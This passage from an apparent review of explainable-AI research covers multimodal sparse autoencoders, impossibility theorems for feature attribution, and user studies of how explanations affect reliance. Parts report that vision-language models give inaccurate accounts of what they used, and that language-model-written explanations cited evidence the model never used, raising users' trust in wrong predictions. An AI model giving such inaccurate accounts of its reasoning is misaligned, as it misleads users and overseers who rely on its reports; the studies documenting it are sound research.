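The paper's main result is a concept alignment of 0.80, compared with 0.22 for a Universal Sparse Autoencoder trained on the same three streams. To calculate it, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found the 50 test images that most strongly activated a feature in each stream and counted the labels on those images. They compared the counts from two streams with a generalised Jaccard similarity, which takes the smaller and the larger of the two counts for each label:

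$$J=\frac{\text{sum of the smaller counts}}{\text{sum of the larger counts}}$$

If one stream's images have 40 "cat" labels and 10 "sofa" labels, and the other's have 30 and 20, the similarity is (30 + 10) / (40 + 20) = 0.67. The researchers averaged this over all features and pairs of streams. They also trained versions without the shared selection or the cross-reconstruction loss:

| Method | Selection of features | Cross-reconstruction loss | Features active in all streams | Jaccard similarity |
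|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Shared | Yes | 84.4% | 0.80 |
| Variant | Shared | No | 98.2% | 0.73 |
| Variant | Separate | Yes | 43.6% | 0.26 |
| Variant | Separate | No | 85.7% | 0.17 |
| Universal Sparse Autoencoder | Separate | Its own version | 45.3% | 0.22 |

The share of features active in all streams is a poor measure of alignment. With separate selection and no cross-reconstruction loss, 85.7% of features were active somewhere in every stream, slightly more than in SPARC, but their similarity was only 0.17 because they responded to different things in each stream.

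The Jaccard score is more informative, but shared selection raises it directly. A feature can be active in a stream only for images where the combined scores selected it, so all three streams draw their top 50 images from the same pool. With 64 features selected for each of about 113,000 test images, the average pool has about 900 images. If a rare feature were selected for exactly 50 images and active in every stream for all of them, the three lists would be identical and the score would be 1, whatever the streams had learned. Adding the cross-reconstruction loss, which targets shared meaning more directly, raises the score only from 0.73 to 0.80.

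The comparison with the Universal Sparse Autoencoder is uneven because SPARC's streams select features jointly, while the Universal Sparse Autoencoder's streams each select features separately. Joint selection also affects SPARC's reconstruction scores. A code taken from a caption can explain 41% of the variation in DINOv2's activations, but by SPARC's definition the image streams helped select the features in that code.

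A fairer test would give the trained encoders one stream at a time. The encoders may well have learned to make matching selections, since training rewards them for raising the same features together. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues don't report a Jaccard score for this test, but they report how often a code from one stream retrieves its exact partner from another. These retrieval scores are low, which suggests that the encoders selected different features for each stream, because partners with the same selected features would be easy to match.

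| Query and target (Open Images) | SPARC | Separate selection with cross-reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP image to DINOv2 | 35.2% | 36.6% |
| DINOv2 to CLIP image | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| CLIP image to caption | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Caption to CLIP image | 3.1% | 1.0% |

Shared selection gave no advantage between the two image encoders, although the Jaccard score was 0.80 with it and 0.26 without it. It did help between images and captions, but CLIP's original activations found the right caption 9.8% of the time, almost three times as often as SPARC's codes. On a second dataset, MS-COCO, SPARC found the right caption for 42% of images, compared with 37% for the variant without shared selection.

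The researchers also searched with uncaptioned photographs from outside the dataset, and many searches returned sensible results. In one failure, SPARC's DINOv2 code for a photograph retrieved captions about mountains and a sewing machine, while its CLIP code for the same photograph retrieved five captions about dogs.

Fine detail is another weakness. A caption can guide a heatmap over DINOv2, which was trained without text. On a segmentation test, these heatmaps scored 0.143, close to CLIP's 0.157. But prompts for a cat's ears, eyes and nose produced nearly the same map, and the prompt "grass" highlighted a dog. The labels are also unreliable for very common objects. More than 500 features were labelled "person", and some of them were active in pictures without people.

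### The price of sharing, and the need for pairs

A shared dictionary describes each model less completely. SPARC's autoencoder captured 87% of the variation in CLIP's text activations with separate selection, but 73% with shared selection. When the researchers went from three streams to ten, the figure for DINOv2's own activations fell from 69% to 38%. In a run with three vision models, reconstructions of one, Swin, were worse than predicting its average.

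In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that sharing is difficult partly because models represent the same concept in different directions for images and text. They trained separate autoencoders on image and text activations from models such as CLIP, which place both kinds of input in one space, and compared the image and text features for 65 kinds of object. The mean cosine distance between the two features was 0.511, an angle of about 61 degrees. An ordinary autoencoder with enough features will therefore reconstruct its inputs best by learning "cat in a picture" and "cat in a sentence" separately. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, also found that ordinary sparse autoencoders have difficulty learning concepts that are consistent across images and text.

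SPARC avoids part of this problem because each stream has its own decoder, so the direction for "cat" can differ between streams. Lee and colleagues keep the autoencoders separate and match their features afterwards. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) proposes an intermediate approach, a penalty that encourages matching inputs to activate the same features but does not force them to.

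Features that respond to only one modality can still carry shared meaning. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* reports that most features are active almost exclusively for images or for text, but many of them encode more than the type of input. Counting only the features active in both modalities would therefore underestimate how much the modalities share.

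All these ways of aligning features need paired data. Pairs are easy to get for several vision models, because the same photograph can go through every model. Pairing images with text requires captions, and other combinations can be harder. The bank has a letter and two years of transactions from each applicant, but they don't describe the same thing. The letter might explain an illness that no transaction shows, and forcing both to activate the same features would either remove the illness from the letter's features or falsely add it to those of the transactions.

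*MP-MNCA* (2026) met this difficulty with gene activity and microscope images from the same tissue. Its adaptation of SPARC lets each modality keep some private features. SPARC assumes that examples are independent, but neighbouring spots in a tissue are not, so the adaptation also smooths the data between them.

### Do tools for studying model internals transfer?

Agarwal, whose position paper also criticised separate heatmaps, argues that tools for studying the inside of language models do not yet transfer to multimodal models. Image and text encoders have no common units to examine, and the layers that merge their outputs mix information that is then hard to separate. Agarwal also argues that sparse autoencoders trained separately on each modality lose the connections between modalities, while a joint autoencoder quickly becomes too large to train.

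The supporting example uses the *logit lens*, which converts a language model's intermediate activations into word predictions to show how an answer develops from layer to layer. Agarwal applied it to a model that reads both graphs and text. The predictions at text positions changed across layers, but those at graph positions stayed the same and were uninformative. The method did fail here, but the case was favourable to the argument because the graph inputs had no corresponding words.

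*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* reaches the more optimistic conclusion that interpretability tools built for language models can work on multimodal models with moderate changes, particularly when the model treats visual and textual inputs alike.

| Tool | Use beyond text | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, small classifiers that test what a layer encodes | Found that middle layers capture interactions between image and text best | Need labelled data and new training for each model |
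| Logit lens | Helped to detect invented details in answers about images | Largely untried on models that both read and generate images |
| Causal tracing | Located layers that guide answers about pictures | Few architectures and tasks tested |
| Steering vectors, directions added to activations to change behaviour | Control the content of generated images | Usually need further training of the model |
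| Sparse autoencoders | Applied to CLIP and to the speech model Whisper | Little evidence yet that they can control a model's behaviour |

These examples contradict the broad claim that the tools don't transfer. SPARC also shows that a joint dictionary requires a manageable amount of compute, at least when it works on saved activations. But a tool that transfers can still produce different results in different kinds of model. In language models, causal tracing located factual recall in the middle layers. In image generators, it found visual concepts spread across the main network and concentrated only in the text encoder.

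Agarwal's narrower complaint, that the tools don't show how one modality changes the processing of another, has more support. According to the survey, few studies have examined how a model's neurons change when an image is added to the same text. SPARC doesn't show how modalities interact either. It can show that a payslip and a letter both activate a "salary" feature, but DINOv2 and CLIP encode their inputs separately, so there is no joint decision to explain. The forgery model that requires both cues could activate exactly the same features as the one that adds them.

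### Asking a model what it used

Words can describe any model and any kind of data, and applicants already know how to read them. The simplest way to get an explanation in words is to ask the model. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested whether such explanations are true. They gave a vision-language model part of an input and asked what its answer was, what it would answer if the missing part were restored, and whether the available evidence was sufficient. Then they restored the missing part and compared the model's new answer with what it had said.

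They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open-weight models. The tasks were to sort films into genres from a plot summary and a poster, solve two types of mathematical problem presented as both text and a picture, and answer questions about driving scenes with three of a car's six cameras hidden.

| Task | Median predicted change in answers | Median actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
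| Whether a function is even or odd | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% |

Answers changed more often than the model had predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and never changed in the other two.

These predictions are a harsh test because the model has to name a specific new answer without seeing the missing evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it keeps its current answer and a 10% chance that it switches to each of seven others. The best single guess is still the current answer, so even a forecaster who knew these probabilities would always predict no change and be wrong 70% of the time.

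The question about sufficiency avoids this problem, but the models did badly on it too. On films, when a model called the evidence insufficient, restoring what had been removed changed its answer in a median of 78% of cases, so these warnings are worth taking seriously. But the models gave a warning for only 14% of the inputs where the answer later changed, so the absence of one provides little reassurance.

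The wording of the request affects the size of the gap. The standard prompt included a hint that repeating an answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. For two models, removing that hint raised the median predicted change on films from 10% to 32%. Across all alternative wordings, actual change still exceeded predicted change in 52 of 64 comparisons.

Explanations that models gave after answering were also unreliable. When models had both the plot and the poster, they indicated in 14% of cases that neither alone would have led to the same answer, but this was true in 38% of cases. They did better at naming the relevant cameras in driving scenes. When a model's statement singled out one half of the cameras, that half contained the annotated evidence 97% of the time. This may show only that the models could locate the evidence, since a person could also name the right camera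 without knowing how the model reached its answer.

### Turning attributions into reports

A language model can also write up attributions that have already been calculated. Kamalov (2026) examined this approach in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, for a model that predicts whether mild cognitive impairment will become Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. Its inputs include brain scans, spinal-fluid tests, genotype and cognitive tests. Many patients lack the expensive tests, so the software fills the gaps with substitutes.

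The study used 307 people with complete records, hid every combination of four costly modalities, and later restored them to see what changed. It measured *phantom attribution*, the share of the total absolute score that goes to tests the patient never had:

$$\mathrm{PAM}=\frac{\sum_{k\in M}|\phi_k|}{\sum_{k}|\phi_k|}$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the Shapley value of modality $k$ and $M$ is the set of missing modalities. Across five ways of handling missing data, the share was 12% to 23%, rising to 28% to 45% when all four were missing. Kamalov notes that the share depends on the baseline used for the attribution. If the fixed value substituted for a missing test is also the baseline, that test automatically scores zero, so a low share may reflect the choice of baseline as much as the quality of the model.

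Four language models then wrote 51,200 reports under different instructions. Without special instructions, the open-weight models acknowledged missing tests 48% of the time. Listing the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88% and made the reports about twenty times less likely to cite a missing test as evidence.

Statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction were harder to correct. They were right in 27% to 41% of cases, so reversing every statement would have made them more accurate. Checking the statements and asking for corrections raised accuracy to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for the proprietary one. The researchers got the correct answers from records in which they could restore the hidden test, but a doctor deciding whether to order a scan couldn't do this because the result doesn't exist yet.

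The same checks didn't fix errors about whether a modality raised or lowered the risk. The open-weight models described the attributions correctly in 86% to 88% of such claims under every set of instructions, and larger models did better. More phantom attribution also made the report more likely to cite a missing test, so good writing can't correct faulty scores.

### Describing activations in words

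A language description can also start from a model's activations instead of its inputs. The multimodal survey describes TextSpan, which labels parts of CLIP by finding the phrases whose text vectors best account for each part's output. SpLiCE rewrites CLIP's image vector as a short combination of word concepts. Both methods rely on CLIP placing images and text in the same space. According to the survey, these descriptions mostly cover simple concepts such as colour and location, and researchers have done little to test them on other kinds of model.

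A more flexible approach trains a language model to read activations and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues did this in *Activation Oracles* (2025), and their system could recover facts that a model had learned in further training, even when the prompt didn't mention them. They examined only language models, so the results don't show that the approach works for images or sound. Applying it to an image encoder would require training examples that pair the encoder's activations with questions and known answers. The language model's answers would also need the kind of test that Javadov and colleagues used, because a fluent description of an activation can be wrong about how the encoder uses it.

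## Do impossibility theorems rule out a universal method?

Every method described so far fails somewhere, but that doesn't show that a better one couldn't work everywhere. Several theorems prove that no method of a certain kind can meet a certain requirement. Whether they rule out a universal method depends on how strict that requirement is.

### One score for two opposite models

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a user can infer about a model from its attributions. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Completeness is the property that Integrated Gradients introduced, with the change in output now measured from the average over a set of baselines:

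$$\sum_j\phi_j(f,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

*Linearity* means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs:

$$\phi_j(af+bg,\,x)=a\,\phi_j(f,x)+b\,\phi_j(g,x)$$

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also requires a *moderately rich* class of models. Roughly, the class must contain functions that behave differently near an input and can be adjusted further away, for example by adding a few linear pieces. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

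A loan model with one input shows how the proof works. Suppose the input is debt, measured in years of income, the baseline is no debt, and the applicant owes three years' income. Models A and B estimate the risk of default as follows, with straight lines between the values:

| Debt | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 (applicant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

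Debt gets a score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in both models. Completeness requires this value because there is only one input to receive the difference. But paying off debt equal to half a year's income would lower the risk to 0.7 under model A and raise it to 0.9 under model B.

Averaging over many baselines doesn't solve the problem, because one can change model B's output at other levels of debt until its average matches model A's. This step requires a moderately rich class of models. Adding the same function of other inputs to both models doesn't help either, because a linear method then adds the same amounts to both sets of scores.

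Suppose the applicant wants to know whether slightly less debt would lower the risk, and applies some rule to the scores to get a yes or a no. Let sensitivity be the probability that the rule correctly gives "yes", for whichever "yes" model it handles worst. Specificity is the same for "no". The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Random guessing already reaches this limit. Someone who ignores the explanation and answers "yes" at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. A rule based on the scores can't do better here, because both models produce a score of 0.6 and the rule can't distinguish them.

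This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that SHAP misleads half of all applicants. If the bank had built its model so that more debt never lowers the risk, model B would be impossible and the applicant could learn something useful from the score of 0.6. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete. At the applicant's debt, the gradient is 0.2 for model A and −0.2 for model B, so it distinguishes the two models.

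### Asking the model directly

Models like B might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with trained networks. Integrated Gradients and SHAP often performed close to random guessing on these networks too. The theory applies to several common uses of attributions, including describing a model's local behaviour, finding features the model should not rely on, and advising people how to change a decision.

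The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model about it. In the example, running the model once with a debt of 2.5 shows whether it is A or B. Questions about many possible changes take more queries, but Kernel SHAP also needs more than one. Once the question is fixed, repeated queries can outperform much more complicated attribution methods.

### What does an explanation rule out?

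Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, approached the problem from the user's side. Suppose the user knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions. Learning the prediction for one applicant leaves the functions $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ that agree with it. Learning the explanation as well leaves a smaller or equal set, $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is *informative* if this second set can produce fewer patterns of outputs on a random sample $S$ of other inputs:

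$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\big)>0$$

The November 2026 version of the paper proves results for gradients, SHAP and two kinds of explanation that don't score inputs. An *anchor* is a rule that covers the applicant, such as "debt above two years' income", together with the share of cases under the rule that get the same decision. A *counterfactual* is an example that gets the opposite decision.

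| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
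| Nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

The proof for gradients relies on being able to change a function's slope in a tiny region around the applicant without changing its output at any other point in a finite sample. The slope at the applicant therefore doesn't constrain the function's outputs at those other points. SHAP scores depend on more of the model, but only on its average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A random sample of continuous values almost never contains such an input, and a deep enough tree can fit the sample while keeping the required scores.

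The impossibility results apply even to simple additive models if their parts can be arbitrarily complicated. SHAP recovers the contribution of each part exactly, but we still can't infer anything certain about other applicants from it. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the results hold for any finite number of them.

An explanation counts as informative only if it rules something out with certainty, which is a strict standard. A user who considers smooth models more likely than jagged ones could still learn from a gradient, but Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work. Their proofs cover only tabular data, so the question remains open for text and other kinds of data. The standard is lenient in another respect, because an explanation can meet it by restricting the model in one very small region.

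The nearest counterfactual gives information about a whole region, because every applicant closer to the original applicant than the counterfactual gets the same decision as the original. An anchor without exceptions also identifies a region where the decision stays the same. Both remain informative for complex models, so complexity alone doesn't make every explanation useless. But software usually searches for a close counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, and then the guarantee about closer applicants no longer applies.

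### Rankings that depend on the random seed

The bank may retrain its model on the same data with a different random seed and find that another feature has become the most important. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of features can avoid this problem and also meet two other demands when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. Their theorem, published in May 2026, concerns importance over a whole dataset, such as the average absolute SHAP value. It requires three properties:

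- A *faithful* ranking puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ more importance.
- A *stable* ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- A *complete* ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other. This has nothing to do with the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

The theorem rests on the *Rashomon property*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It holds when several equally good models rely on different features. Formally, for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, there are models $f$ and $f'$ with

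$$\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)\quad\text{and}\quad\varphi_k(f')>\varphi_j(f')$$

Let $j$ be income and $k$ the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking must put one above the other. If it puts income first, a stable ranking must do so for both models. But $f'$ relies more on the ratio, so a faithful ranking must put the ratio first for $f'$, which is a contradiction. Putting the ratio first leads to the same contradiction for $f$, which relies more on income.

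Collinearity makes such pairs of models likely. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model gives another model that is just as accurate, with the two importance scores swapped. In boosted trees, where each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, whichever feature the first tree happens to use supplies much of the information the two features share, so the other has less to contribute.

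A computer proof checker has verified the theorem, which shows that a ranking from one model can't represent all the models that the same data could have produced. If two models rely on different features, faithful explanations of them have to differ, so the theorem doesn't show that SHAP describes either model wrongly.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The problem also occurs outside tabular data. *Signal or noise?* trained networks on electrocardiograms with different random seeds. All of them performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. Even for the simple task of recognising a normal heart rhythm, it was 0.57.

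A ranking's stability depends on how similar the features are. Two perfectly interchangeable features are equally likely to appear in either order. In a simulation with groups of five correlated features, the order of a pair changed between 16% and 19% of the time. The paper's numerical predictions are also less exact than its theorem. At a correlation of 0.9, its basic formula predicts that boosted trees use the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as the other, but the measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

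The ranking becomes stable again if the features' real effects differ enough, but the paper is inconsistent about how large the difference must be. For a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, one table gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero. Conditional Shapley values don't remove the problem when the two features have equal effects and symmetrical causal roles.

### Averaging over retrained models

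The way to avoid the impossibility result is to leave some pairs of features unranked. Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which trains many models with different seeds, averages each feature's importance over them, and reports a tie when the averages are too close to separate.

Suppose income scores 0.4 and the debt ratio 0.2 in half of all retrained models, and the scores are reversed in the other half. If each feature leads equally often in the ensemble, both average 0.3. An ensemble of 25 models can't divide equally, however. If income leads in 13 and the ratio in 12, the averages are 0.304 and 0.296, and another 25 models could easily reverse them. Averaging alone therefore doesn't produce a tie. DASH also needs a tolerance, which it sets by comparing the difference with its standard error:

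$$Z=\frac{0.304-0.296}{0.2/\sqrt{25}}=0.2$$

A value below 1.96 counts as a tie. In the simulation, averaging 25 models lowered the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. Features with almost equal importance need more models. The order of one pair in a breast-cancer dataset still changed 29.8% of the time with 25 models, although the paper's summary gives a rate below 1%.

Averaging also changes what a ranking describes, from one model to what the training procedure tends to produce. A refused applicant, however, has been judged by one model. The paper suggests that a refusal letter should name income and the debt ratio as joint factors. That letter would be the same after retraining, but it would misdescribe the decision if the bank's current model relies almost entirely on income. The average would be more useful to someone auditing the bank's training procedure.

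### A good fit in one neighbourhood

The methods in the first section also disagree because they describe different changes to the input. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight of the best-known methods fit a linear function to the model in some neighbourhood of the input. Gradient saliency uses vanishingly small random changes, and SmoothGrad uses larger ones. Integrated Gradients scales the whole input between zero and its actual value. LIME, Kernel SHAP and Occlusion switch units on and off, with different weights for different combinations. Grad-CAM doesn't fit a linear function in this way.

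Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns the explanation's error outside its own neighbourhood. Let $\mathcal G$ be the simple functions that can serve as explanations, and let $\ell$ measure the error of such a function $g$ at an input. The distance from the model $f$ to this class is the smallest worst-case error that any simple function can achieve:

$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\,\max_x\,\ell(f,g,x)$$

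However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$ in some other neighbourhood. One can prove this by building a neighbourhood around the input where the explanation's error is largest.

For the joint forgery model, which outputs 1 only when both cues are present, the best linear function is wrong by 0.25 on every combination of cues. Any other linear function is wrong by more on at least one combination. The additive forgery model is itself linear, so the distance is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

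The theorem doesn't establish that the bad neighbourhood matters to anyone, since it might contain only applications that no one would ever submit. But Han and colleagues also ran ordinary experiments, in which the best method clearly depended on the test. They explained a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 indicators, then disturbed the features that each method ranked lowest. When they replaced these features with zeros, Integrated Gradients and the three on-off methods identified unimportant features best. When they added random noise instead, gradient saliency and SmoothGrad did best. Covert and colleagues had seen the same kind of match between method and test with handwritten digits.

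Han and colleagues recommend choosing methods that can exactly recover a model when it is simple. For a linear model with continuous inputs, gradient saliency returns the weights, while Integrated Gradients and LIME return each weight multiplied by its input. Han and colleagues therefore favour gradients for continuous data and methods that switch features on and off for binary data. They consider none of the eight methods suitable for data with more than two discrete values.

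The recommendation holds only for someone who wants the weights. A weight changes with the units of its input, as with income in the loan table, but the product of the weight and the input does not. An applicant who wants to compare the contributions of income and credit history may reasonably prefer the product.

### What a general procedure would have to specify

These theorems do not depend on the type of data. Whether the input is a photograph, a letter or a table, two models can have the same score and behave in opposite ways, and equally good models can rely on different parts of the input. The theorems rule out guarantees that cover every question about every sufficiently complex model, but they allow a general procedure in which the user specifies the question, the neighbourhood and the acceptable error.

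The question being asked matters even for a very simple model. Suppose a model predicts default from two columns, an income column that combines regular salary with a one-off bonus and a column for the bonus alone. If only salary affects default, a good model subtracts the bonus from the income. The bonus may have no statistical connection with default, but it gets a score because the model uses it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and criticises SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and other popular methods for giving them importance. The score is misleading for someone studying the causes of default, but correct for a developer who wants to know what the model computes.

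With the question settled, a procedure can come with a guarantee. The bank could ask what share of realistic versions of an application, each with debt up to 10% lower, its model would approve. If it draws $n$ versions at random, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality keeps the estimate within $\epsilon$ of the true share with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

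For an error of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, 738 queries are enough. The number is the same for a table with five columns and a scan with a million pixels, however complicated the model is. Generating realistic versions still takes a different method for each kind of data, and the guarantee covers only the versions that method can produce.

The answer also describes only a share of the versions, so it can miss rare exceptions. If the model refused one version in 10,000, a sample of 738 would probably contain no refusals. An applicant with a particular repayment plan needs a more specific answer, which the bank can get by running that plan through the model.

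## Do explanations that help one user or task help another?

Researchers can prove mathematically what follows from an explanation, but they need experiments to find out whether reading it helps people make better decisions. The results may depend on the users and their tasks, even if the model and the explanation stay the same.

### One skin model, four purposes

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, trained a network to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. Different people would want to know different things about such a model:

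| Purpose | Who asks | Question | Information that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Developer | Does the model rely on something beside the mole, such as a ruler? | Heatmaps for many photographs, then tests with the ruler removed |
| Auditing | Hospital or regulator | Does the model work equally well on dark and light skin? | Error rates for each group |
| Deciding whether to rely on a prediction | Doctor or patient | Is the model wrong about this mole? | Its error rate on similar cases, and evidence the user can check |
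| Contesting a decision | Patient refused a referral | Was the photograph good enough, and what would have changed the result? | The photograph, the threshold for referral and the output for a new photograph |

A heatmap could show the developer that the model relies on the ruler. It would help the patient less, because a model can rely on the mole and still misclassify it. The auditor may not need an explanation. Xu and colleagues measured a 2.1-percentage-point gap in accuracy between skin tones by testing the model on labelled photographs.

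### Predicting what a model will do

Developers and auditors both benefit from being able to predict how a model will behave. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people do this on two kinds of data. One network classified film review excerpts as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Thirty-two undergraduates made 2,166 predictions about the networks' outputs.

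In one test, participants studied 16 examples, predicted the network's output for new ones, then studied the same 16 with explanations and predicted again. In the other test, they saw an input and the network's output, then predicted its output for an edited version of the input. The networks were right and wrong equally often, so participants couldn't succeed by working out the correct answer. The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed after they saw explanations, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

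| Explanation | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Similar example (prototype) | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Steps that would flip the output | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

The evidence is too weak to conclude that LIME helps people with tables but not with text. The difference between its two results is about 10 points, with an uncertainty of roughly 13 points either way. LIME's result on tables is also the only clear one among ten comparisons, and correcting for the number of comparisons would raise its p-value from 0.014 to about 0.14. Hase and Bansal advise caution because their intervals are wide.

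Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. There was no evidence that these ratings predicted whether participants would be right. On the tables, the combined explanation got the second-highest rating, although it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied how explanations affect reliance on an AI's answers. In one task, people chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In the other, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam. The AI was right 60% of the time in the main experiments on both tasks. A person's accuracy then depends on how often they follow its correct answers ($a$) and how often they replace its wrong answers with the right one ($r$):

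$$\text{accuracy}=0.6\,a+0.4\,r$$

Each row describes a separate group of 20 people:

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Followed correct answers | Fixed wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
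| LSAT | Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, explanations added no significant benefit over the AI's answer alone. In a smaller experiment with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

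On the LSAT, the language model's explanations raised users' accuracy by 24 points. By the formula, 16 of those points came from users following more of the AI's correct answers and 8 from fixing more of its wrong ones. The users who saw these explanations were the only LSAT group to score above the 60% they could have got by always copying the AI.

The contrast may arise because readers can check a written argument against a written question more easily than they can match a description of shapes to a picture. But the experiments can't isolate the effect of the data type, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 explained the LSAT questions. ChatGPT-5 is the newer model and may have written better explanations.

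### Lay people and doctors

In a *Nature Medicine* study from August 2026, Xu and colleagues compared users with different levels of expertise. They asked 623 people without medical training to classify 12 photographs as melanoma or harmless, with and without help from their network. The network was right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows how the help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

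| Shown with the prediction | Network right | Network wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made people follow the network more, whether it was right or wrong. People who had them did better overall because the network was right five times out of six, though the overall differences between the four groups were not significant. Assuming the gains and losses in the table stayed the same, people with written explanations would do no better than people with no help if the network were right only 61% of the time.

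Another model, GPT-4V, wrote these explanations, so they also couldn't show how the network had reached its prediction. When the network mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V cited the mole's uneven shape, which is a warning sign of melanoma. This sounded convincing, so people relied more on the network without learning how it worked.

The researchers also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. The doctors were right 11.5% of the time without help, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, though this difference was not significant. Wrong predictions barely affected the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience.

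That interpretation needs caution because the accuracy of someone who is right 11.5% of the time can fall by at most 11.5 percentage points, whereas the lay participants started at 69.7%. To compare levels of expertise on one task, the researchers also tested 320 medical students. More of them were "deferential", meaning that they were never right when the AI was wrong. But a doctor with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would still get two such cases wrong 78% of the time, so the measure partly reflects low skill.

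Doctors were also more likely to count as deferential if they saw the AI's prediction before making their own diagnosis. With written explanations, the share of deferential doctors rose by 19 points. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports a suggestion that users be made to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but the order made no difference to final accuracy in the experiment.

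### What the user already knows

Expertise can also vary from one question to the next. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked participants how familiar they were with each problem. People who knew the answer could judge the AI's solution without an explanation. Those who thought they could solve the problem with more time did best with arguments for and against the AI's answer. The least helpful explanation for them was a summary of the model's reasoning. But for people who couldn't solve the problem at all, such a summary was much better than seeing only the answer.

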